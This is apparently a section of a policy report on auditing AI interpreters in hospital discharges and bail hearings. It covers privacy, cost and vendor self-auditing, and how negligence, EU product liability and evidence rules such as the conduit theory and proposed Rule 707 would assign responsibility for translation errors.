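### A discharge conversation

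Suppose a Vietnamese-speaking woman is going home at 7 p.m. with a new blood thinner. The nurse has to arrange a taxi, explain the tablets, list the signs of bleeding that mean she should come back, and tell her to stop taking ibuprofen, which can cause serious bleeding when taken with a blood thinner. The hospital's AI interpreter has passed its low-stakes test in Vietnamese but is still being trialed for conversations about medicines.

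The nurse offers a qualified interpreter for the whole conversation. The patient is happy to use the software to discuss the taxi, and an interpreter joins by video for the rest. A qualified translator has already reviewed the machine translation of the patient's written instructions, as Section 1557 requires.

The AI keeps running silently while a human interpreter speaks to the patient. When the nurse says "Stop taking ibuprofen", the interpreter conveys it correctly, but the AI produces "You can keep taking ibuprofen". The raters grade this error as critical, and it counts against the software in the trial even though it never endangered the patient. The auditor replays earlier discharge conversations to see if the software also reverses instructions to stop other medicines.

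Now suppose the video service fails and the nurse uses the AI as a stopgap. The AI wrongly tells the patient she can keep taking ibuprofen. Because the AI filled in for an interpreter in a high-stakes conversation, a bilingual reviewer checks the recording that evening and finds the error. A qualified interpreter and a nurse phone the patient before she takes another tablet, then go through her other instructions. The hospital bars the AI from interpreting Vietnamese conversations about medicines and sends the details of the error to ECRI.

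The phone call requires a reviewer and an interpreter that evening, but the hospital was using the AI because it couldn't reach an interpreter. If it can't staff the review, it may do better to delay the discharge until the video service is working. A few more hours in hospital are tedious and expensive, but usually less dangerous than going home with the wrong instruction.

### A bail hearing

A bail hearing may last only a few minutes, and nearly everything in it is high-stakes. The judge needs to know where the accused would live and may then set conditions for release. If the accused says, "My brother can't take me until Friday," and the interpretation omits "until Friday", the judge may conclude that he has nowhere to go and keep him in jail. If the judge orders him to stay away from his wife's home and he hears "stay at your wife's home", the police could arrest him the next day for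 being there.

Spulak's guide requires a qualified interpreter for this hearing. AI could run in the background so that the court learns how it performs, but the judge and the accused shouldn't hear it. The court would record each speaker and the interpreter on separate channels, including anything the accused hears through earphones. An auditor would mark the passages about the accused's address, ties to the area and release conditions. Those passages are short enough for a second interpreter to check all of them the same day, which matters because a later correction can't undo a weekend spent in jail.

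The decision is hardest when the court can't find an interpreter for a language, even by video. An adjournment may keep the accused in custody, so waiting also harms him. One compromise would let the judge use an AI interpreter to release him but not to detain him, and a qualified interpreter would repeat the release conditions within a day. That would prevent a machine's omission from putting someone in jail. But a mistranslated answer could still lead the judge to release a dangerous person, which would put the alleged victim at risk. Spulak's guide would rule out this compromise, and a court would need good evidence from silent trials before trying it.

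### Privacy, cost and self-auditing vendors

An audit needs recordings of people discussing illnesses and criminal charges. Section 1557 requires language services to protect patients' privacy, and Spulak warns that free translation software may use what people enter to train future versions. A hospital could keep the recordings on its own systems, delete most of them after a short period and prevent the vendor from training on them. Patients should be able to refuse recording without losing access to an interpreter. If many refuse, the sample may be unrepresentative, so the auditor should report the number of refusals.

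Some conversations are too sensitive to record, such as a defendant's private talk with a lawyer. Scripted tests are then the only evidence of an AI interpreter's accuracy, and they can't show whether it made an error in the real conversation. This is a strong reason not to use AI interpreters for such conversations.

Auditing an AI interpreter can also cost more than the human interpreters it replaces. By Singh and colleagues' estimates, AI saves about $8.70 on a ten-minute conversation. If auditing one language costs $100,000 a year, the software has to replace about 11,500 such conversations a year to pay for the audit. A hospital with many Spanish-speaking patients might have that many. If interpreters were available, a hospital with 200 Burmese conversations a year could buy telephone interpreting for all of them for about $1,750, and shouldn't use the AI. Hospitals could share the cost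 of testing a version they all use, though each would still have to check its own recordings.

Vendors that audit themselves can, even unintentionally, choose easy conversations, train the software on the test scripts or grade a critical error as major. An independent auditor should choose the recordings, keep some test scripts secret and publish failures as well as passes. The auditor can also plant known errors in the material raters review to check that they catch them. An auditor paid by the vendor can lose the next contract by failing the product, so paying the auditor from a fund shared by several hospitals would help. Hospitals that have cut their interpreting budgets have similar incentives, so the same precautions should apply to their internal audits.

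Schabacker wants suppliers to disclose what data they used, in something like a nutrition label. For an AI interpreter, a useful label would list critical errors by language, topic and version, with the number of conversations tested. A buyer could then see that a product with excellent Spanish results had never been tested on a Somali conversation about medicines.

### Languages that fail the test

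A strict audit will probably fail software most often in the languages with the fewest interpreters. Withdrawing the software would leave no software errors to record, even if some conversations then had no interpreter at all. The audit should therefore also count conversations that had no interpreter, human or software, and report that number beside the critical errors.

Spulak suggests that court policies specify whether and how staff must try to find a human interpreter before using a machine. A hospital could apply this to software that narrowly failed its audit. Staff would first try to reach interpreters in person, by telephone and by video, and record each attempt. If every attempt failed and waiting would be more dangerous than using the software, they could use it for the most urgent questions, tell the patient that it makes serious errors, and have a qualified interpreter review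 the conversation as soon as possible. The permission would expire after a few months so that the hospital couldn't keep using the software instead of looking for interpreters.

Software that makes clinically significant errors in more than half of its renderings, as Google Translate did in Feinberg and colleagues' Burmese test, could mislead a doctor in an emergency. Pointing to the painful place, using pictures or finding a relative by phone may be safer for the first few minutes. The hospital could still use the software to ask which language the patient speaks, since a wrong answer would soon become obvious.

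## Who answers for the harm, and what an audit proves

In the discharge example, a reviewer found that the AI interpreter had told a patient she could keep taking ibuprofen, and a nurse phoned her in time. Suppose instead that nobody checks the recording, and the patient takes ibuprofen with her new blood thinner, bleeds into her stomach and spends two weeks in intensive care.

To win compensation in an American court, she would usually have to prove negligence, which means showing that a defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused her a loss. Her hospital bills prove the loss, but the other elements are harder to prove against some defendants than others.

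### One error, five possible defendants

The nurse clearly owed the patient a duty. Whether the nurse was careless depends on what alternatives were available. Using the hospital's software after the video interpreting service failed may have been reasonable, but using a free app to avoid a five-minute wait probably wasn't, at least for instructions about a blood thinner.

The hospital is liable for its employees' negligence and for its own decisions. It let staff use the software for conversations about medicines before the software had passed its test, and it failed to staff the evening review. It also had a regulatory duty to offer a qualified interpreter, and in many states a jury may treat breaking a safety rule as evidence of negligence. For most patients, the hospital would be the obvious defendant.

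The interpreting company's video service failed, but the company didn't mistranslate anything. The patient would have to show that the company owed a duty to her as well as to the hospital, and that carelessness caused the outage. The hospital might have an easier claim under its contract with the company. If a human interpreter had made the error, the company could try to avoid responsibility by arguing that the interpreter was an independent contractor.

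The software vendor may have tested too little or ignored earlier reports of the same mistake. The model developer, which might have supplied only the speech recogniser, is further removed from the harm. To blame the developer, the patient needs to know which component failed. If the log shows that the recogniser dropped "stop" from "stop taking ibuprofen", the fault began there, but if the transcript is correct, the fault came later. A single speech-to-speech model may not produce a transcript to check.

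A jury can divide the blame among several defendants. In some states each defendant then pays only its own share, so a patient who wins against a bankrupt vendor may never collect the vendor's share.

### Proof without a recording

If no recording exists, the patient can testify that the AI interpreter told her to keep taking ibuprofen, and the hospital will reply that she misremembered. An audit of other conversations doesn't settle what the interpreter told her.

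Suppose the audit found that the software reverses an instruction to stop a medicine 1 time in 200, and that 1 in 20 patients who hear the correct instruction later remember the opposite. If every patient who heard the wrong instruction remembers it accurately, the chance that the software was at fault is

0.005 / (0.005 + 0.995 × 0.05) ≈ 9%

Civil courts generally require a probability above 50%. On these invented figures, the software would have to reverse about 1 instruction in 21 before the error rate alone could meet that standard. The patient's testimony may be convincing for other reasons, but a poor audit result mostly shows that an error was possible.

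The medical record can make her case harder if an AI scribe worked from the nurse's English, because the note may record the correct instruction. US federal courts can order remedies when a party fails to preserve electronic evidence it should have kept for a lawsuit. But they can tell a jury to presume that a lost recording was unfavorable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of it. A hospital that routinely deletes recordings after 30 days to protect privacy might therefore face no penalty. It would protect patients better by keeping the recording of any conversation followed by a complaint or an unexpected readmission, and it could still delete the rest.

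### One word and $71 million

The best-known lawsuit over a misunderstood word involved no interpreter. In 1980 Willie Ramirez, an 18-year-old, arrived at a Florida hospital in a coma. His Cuban family described him as "intoxicado", meaning that something he had eaten or drunk had made him ill. Hospital staff took this to mean "intoxicated" and treated him for a drug overdose. They overlooked bleeding in his brain until it had paralyzed him from the neck down, according to Nelson Hardiman, a health care law firm.

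Accounts differ about who made the mistake. Nelson Hardiman blames an interpreter. The Language Doctors, a company that sells interpreting, writes that nobody asked for one. In Flores's 2006 account in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the paramedics were the first to misunderstand. Gail Price-Wise's 2008 account in *Health Affairs* is the most detailed. She found that no professional interpreter took part because the family and the doctor each thought they understood the other, which is a believable explanation.

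Depending on the version, the defendant would be an interpreting company, a hospital or an ambulance service. The case ended in a settlement usually reported as $71 million, so it set no precedent on which of them should pay. The word caused harm only because doctors relied on it for too long. A scan could have revealed the bleeding whatever the family had said, and a hospital's lawyers would make the same point about an AI interpreter's error.

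### What malpractice claims show

Most claims involve far less money. The National Health Law Program's *The High Costs of Language Barriers in Medical Malpractice* examined claims that one insurer handled in four states between 2005 and 2009. Nelson Hardiman reports that 35 of those claims involved language barriers. Five of the patients died, and others lost limbs or suffered organ damage. The insurer paid more than $2 million in damages and nearly $3 million in legal fees, or roughly $140,000 per language-barrier claim.

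GLOBO, another interpreting vendor, describes what seems to be the same study. The 35 claims were 2.5% of the insurer's total, so it had about 1,400 claims. In 32 of the 35, the health care provider had not used a competent interpreter, and in 12 it had not had important documents translated. *Navigating Informed Consent With a Language Barrier*, from the malpractice insurer MICA, cites research in which clinicians did not use a competent interpreter in 91% of claims. Since 32 out of 35 is 91%, this is probably the same study rather than independent confirmation.

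Claims are a poor measure of how many errors occur. The Patient Safety Authority (2025) found 336 reports of events involving language barriers in Pennsylvania in 2024. Many may have caused no injury, and the 35 claims came from a single insurer, so dividing one number by the other wouldn't show how often events lead to claims. But both numbers are consistent with few problems becoming lawsuits. A missing interpreter is also much easier to prove than a wrong word, which may be why missing interpreters dominate the claims.

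In *The Role of Language Barriers in Medical Liability Claims*, the New York insurer MLMIC reports that it pays out more often on claims with a language barrier. The injuries could be worse, or the cases could be harder to defend because a patient who did not understand the doctor can also argue that her consent was invalid. *ED Malpractice Claims Allege Failure to Obtain Translator* (2018) warns emergency departments that accidentally ticking a box to record that a patient needed a translator can have serious legal consequences. These claims involve human interpreters or none, so they don't show how juries will treat a hospital that used AI.

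### When the software itself is defective

Product liability lets an injured person sue over a defective product, often without proving that its maker was careless. American courts have traditionally applied it to physical goods, and they disagree about whether it covers software. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the design of its app but not over the ideas the app expressed. That distinction would be hard to apply to an AI interpreter, because a defect in its design would reach the patient through the words it produces.

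The European Union's product liability directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, treats software as a product, including AI that runs in the cloud. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, while a 1985 directive still covers products released before then. The new directive does not cover free software unless someone supplies it commercially.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court would consider the product's instructions, its foreseeable uses and any ability to keep learning after release. The court could reasonably find an AI interpreter defective if its maker sold it for hospital discharge conversations in Burmese and it made grave errors in half of them. A single error by an otherwise excellent system would be a harder case, because the public may not be entitled to expect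 perfect interpreting.

The directive also makes it easier for an injured patient to prove her case. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, she can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence it holds, such as test results and logs, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

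They would not necessarily help the patient who has no recording. A manufacturer can't disclose a log it never kept, and her difficulty, that nobody knows what the software said, isn't really one of technical complexity.

The directive covers the makers of defective components, so a European patient could sue the model developer as well as the vendor. A hospital that only uses the software isn't liable under it, but anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can become liable as a manufacturer. A European hospital that wanted to train translation software on its own documents, as Seattle Children's Hospital did, would need legal advice first. An update can also count as a substantial modification, so a vendor that released its first version before December 2026 may not stay exempt for long.

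Member states have until December 9 to write these rules into national law. A patient's lawyer has to rely on that national law, because an EU directive normally can't be enforced directly against a private company, even if a country misses the deadline. Countries can also decide some points themselves, including whether a manufacturer can escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time.

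### Contracts that rule out the obvious use

Vendors' standard terms often limit damages to the fees the customer paid, and some prohibit the uses this report covers. For example, Google's 2025 terms for developers using its Gemini models prohibited use in clinical practice. A vendor might build a medical interpreter on a model whose developer prohibits medical use, and the hospital might never see the developer's terms.

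These terms bind the companies that agreed to them, not the patient, so a disclaimer between vendor and hospital normally doesn't cancel her claim for an injury. In the EU, the directive bars a manufacturer from contracting out of its liability to her. The disclaimer has more effect on who ultimately pays, because a hospital that compensates the patient may be unable to recover the money from the vendor. The patient's lawyer can also quote the disclaimer as proof that the hospital had a warning.

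A vendor that advertises to hospitals while its small print forbids clinical use is in a weaker position, because it could foresee how customers would use the product. Hospitals should try to get written permission for the intended use, a promise to reimburse them for losses caused by the software's errors, and proof that the vendor has enough insurance to cover those losses. They should also ask for the same terms from any developer whose model the vendor uses, although a small hospital has little power to insist.

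### Why courts rarely pay damages

People harmed by bad interpreting in court seldom receive compensation. Judges are immune from lawsuits over their rulings, and that immunity sometimes extends to others who work for the court. The usual remedy for a material error is to correct the record, exclude the evidence or hold a new hearing. The EU's directive would not help much either, because it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not time in jail.

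A single translation error can be enough to exclude evidence. Slator's *Google Translate for Police Translation Communication* quotes a Pennsylvania federal court's observation that Google Translate "need only fail once to obviate a suspect's consent". The court would not presume the app's accuracy without further verification, though the driver in the case did not win. An audit could show that the app is usually right, but the court wanted to know whether it was right in one particular conversation.

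### The interpreter as a conduit

Hearsay is, roughly, an out-of-court statement repeated in court to prove that what it says is true. Courts generally exclude it because nobody can cross-examine the original speaker. An exception lets prosecutors use a defendant's own words against him. An interpreter complicates this exception, because a police officer who doesn't speak the defendant's language can report only the interpreter's English.

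Under the conduit theory, the interpreter is a channel, so the English words legally belong to the defendant. This removes the extra layer of hearsay. It also defeats an objection under the Sixth Amendment, which gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them, because a defendant has no right to confront himself.

Magistrate Judge Ruth Miller of the District Court of the Virgin Islands considered the theory in *United States v. Saldana-Sanchez* (2023). A border officer had questioned Saldana-Sanchez at an airport through an interpreter from the company Lionbridge. The interpreter did not testify at his trial. Miller applied four factors from a 1991 case, *Nazemian*: who supplied the interpreter, whether the interpreter had a motive to mislead, how skilled they were, and whether later events were consistent with the translation.

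The judge found no Sixth Amendment problem. But prosecutors had told her almost nothing about the interpreter's qualifications, and she wanted to hear more before deciding whether the interpreter's words counted as the defendant's. She was less worried about accuracy because the questions were simple, such as where he was born. This is another informal judgment of severity, and it is debatable because a wrong answer about where someone entered the country could decide an illegal entry case.

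Most federal appeal courts that have considered the question follow *Nazemian*, but the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, held in *Charles* (2013) that the defendant and the interpreter are two separate speakers and that the defendant has a right to confront the interpreter. It upheld the conviction anyway, because the trial judge had no binding precedent to follow. The legal scholar Bolitho also rejects the conduit theory, arguing that it rests on a false premise about interpreting. The evidence from hospitals and courts supports Bolitho, since it shows that interpreters add, omit and soften things instead of passing on exactly what was said.

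### Software that can't take an oath

The *Nazemian* factors were meant to establish whether an interpreter was reliable, and the factor that matters most for software is skill. An audit in the same language, on similar conversations, is the natural way to prove that skill. Software looks more like a conduit than a person does because it has no motive to harm the defendant, but without an audit, calling it a conduit just assumes that it was accurate.

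In federal court, the oath is a more basic obstacle. Rule 604 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an interpreter to be qualified and to swear or affirm to make "a true translation". Software can't meaningfully do that. Potts (2026), a law professor, points out that even people can't guarantee a true rendering of everything a witness says. He proposes amending the rule so that interpreters promise "a reasonable degree of professional skill and accuracy" instead. An audit could measure whether software met that standard, but someone would still have to make the promise and answer for breaking it.

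When interpreting happens outside the courtroom, a machine's version may be easier to admit as evidence than a person's. In *Gayle v. State* (Midpage), a court held that a computer-generated report of a phone's messages was not hearsay because no human had made the statement. If a court applied that reasoning to interpreting, an officer in Florida might be able to repeat an app's output in testimony, whereas *Charles* would have required a human interpreter to testify and face questions. The comparison is weak because copying a text message is much simpler than interpreting one, but the hearsay rules don't clearly prevent this result.

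By contrast, a federal magistrate judge in Tampa, Florida, rejected a man's translation of a text message in September 2026, according to Mealey's *Magistrate Judge* (2026). The man had used AI to help translate the message and had sent it himself. Either fact could make a judge suspicious, so the ruling is weak evidence of how a judge would treat an independent translator who used AI.

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, wants to close the gap by extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. He stresses that this would not exclude all such statements, since the hearsay rules already have ways to sort reliable statements from unreliable ones (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026). The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts the federal rules, doubts that hearsay is the right tool, because the remedy for hearsay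 is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

The committee's alternative was Rule 707. It would cover AI output that a party offers without an expert, if that output would count as expert testimony coming from a person. The party would have to show that the output was based on sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied. The draft doesn't mention interpreting, but the rule probably covers it, since courts treat interpreting as a special skill.

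Rule 707 is not in force. After mixed public comments, the committee decided in May 2026 not to advance it, and revised the draft for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) said any version was more than three years away at the earliest. The committee then scheduled a symposium for October, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

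The revised draft is still a useful guide to what a judge might want from an audit. It would ordinarily require an expert, but in exceptional circumstances a party could rely on convincing validation tests that show a low rate of error. Under the committee's note, judges would consider whether the tests resembled the case at hand, whether the training data represented the people involved, whether anyone independent of the developer did the testing, and what records the system keeps. An audit of Spanish interpreting in clinics would be weak evidence on the first two points if the case concerned a police interview in Mixtec. The draft doesn't distinguish grave errors from slight ones, so a party could show a low rate of error by counting many correctly interpreted greetings, even if the few errors were grave.

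### How an audit can help either side

In a negligence case, an audit mainly shows what the hospital knew and what it did about it. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. A defendant is careless if it skips a precaution and

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of that harm. Judges and juries rarely do the arithmetic, but the formula shows where an audit fits in, because it helps to estimate P.

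Suppose a critical error has a 1 in 10 chance of causing an injury worth $300,000, so that each one costs $30,000 on average. By Singh and colleagues' estimates, a telephone interpreter costs about $8.70 more than software for ten minutes. The hospital should pay for the interpreter if doing so prevents more than

8.70 / 30,000 ≈ 0.00029

critical errors per conversation, or about 1 in 3,400. By the rule of three, the hospital would need over 10,000 conversations without a critical error to show that the software was below that rate. A clean audit of 100 conversations is some evidence that the hospital was trying to be careful, but very little evidence that the software was safe.

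An audit that found serious errors helps an injured patient's case against the hospital. If the hospital learned from a March audit that the software sometimes reversed instructions to stop a medicine, and was still using it for those instructions in June, the injury was foreseeable. The same audit could help prove that the software was defective in a claim against the vendor. In criminal cases, American prosecutors have to disclose important evidence that favors the defendant, which could include a police department's audit of its translation app.

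A hospital's lawyer might advise against auditing because the results could become evidence against the hospital. That advice is risky, because a court can decide that a reasonable hospital would have checked. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats responsible for lost barges because the tugs had no working radios to receive storm warnings, even though most tugs at the time had none. A hospital couldn't safely defend itself by showing that few others audit their software. Still, the fear of creating evidence could lead hospitals to sample fewer conversations or avoid rating errors "critical".

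### Protecting the audit or paying the patient

Existing law reduces this fear somewhat. Under a 2005 federal statute, American hospitals can send safety analyses to an approved patient safety organization, and most courts can't make them hand over those analyses. Patients can still get the original medical records. For interpreting, the same approach would sensibly protect the reviewers' grades and discussions but not the recording. A promise of confidentiality alone isn't enough, so a hospital should check that a particular report qualifies before relying on the protection.

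Another federal rule of evidence stops a patient from using repairs made after her injury to prove negligence or a defect. If a hospital withdraws the software the next day, she can't use the withdrawal to prove either one. The rule doesn't protect an audit done before the injury, which is the audit her lawyer would most want.

A safe harbor law would go further by presuming that a hospital had been careful, or even barring the claim, if the hospital had followed an approved audit plan. This would reward hospitals for auditing and give them certainty that no court has yet offered. But a legislature would have to approve a plan before anyone knows which limits and weights predict injuries, and hospitals would have little reason to do more than the plan required. Injured patients whose claims were barred would also get nothing. A narrower version could protect hospitals only from punitive damages,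 so patients could still sue for compensation.

Strict liability would make the vendor pay for injuries caused by the software's errors, however careful it had been. On the figures above, if the software causes one extra critical error in 10,000 conversations, the expected harm is $3 per conversation, less than the $8.70 saved. Using it is not careless under Hand's formula, so an injured patient would lose a negligence claim. Under strict liability the vendor would pay her, and could cover the cost by charging about $3 more per conversation. It would also have a reason to keep auditing, since every error it prevented would save it money.

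Strict liability would still require an injured patient to prove that the software made the error, so it works only if someone keeps the recordings. A legislature could require vendors to keep them for a fixed period and presume an error if they didn't, provided that patients had agreed to the recording.

Strict liability could also drive software out of the languages where it is needed most. A vendor that expected one critical error in every 100 Burmese conversations would have to charge about $300 per conversation to cover the harm, and would probably stop offering Burmese. That is the right result if a telephone interpreter is available, but patients could end up worse off if the alternative is a relative who makes more errors and whom nobody will sue. A public fund that compensated patients for serious interpreting errors, whether made by a person or a machine, would favor neither. It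 would weaken the vendor's incentive to improve, unless vendors and interpreting companies paid into it according to their audited rates of critical errors.
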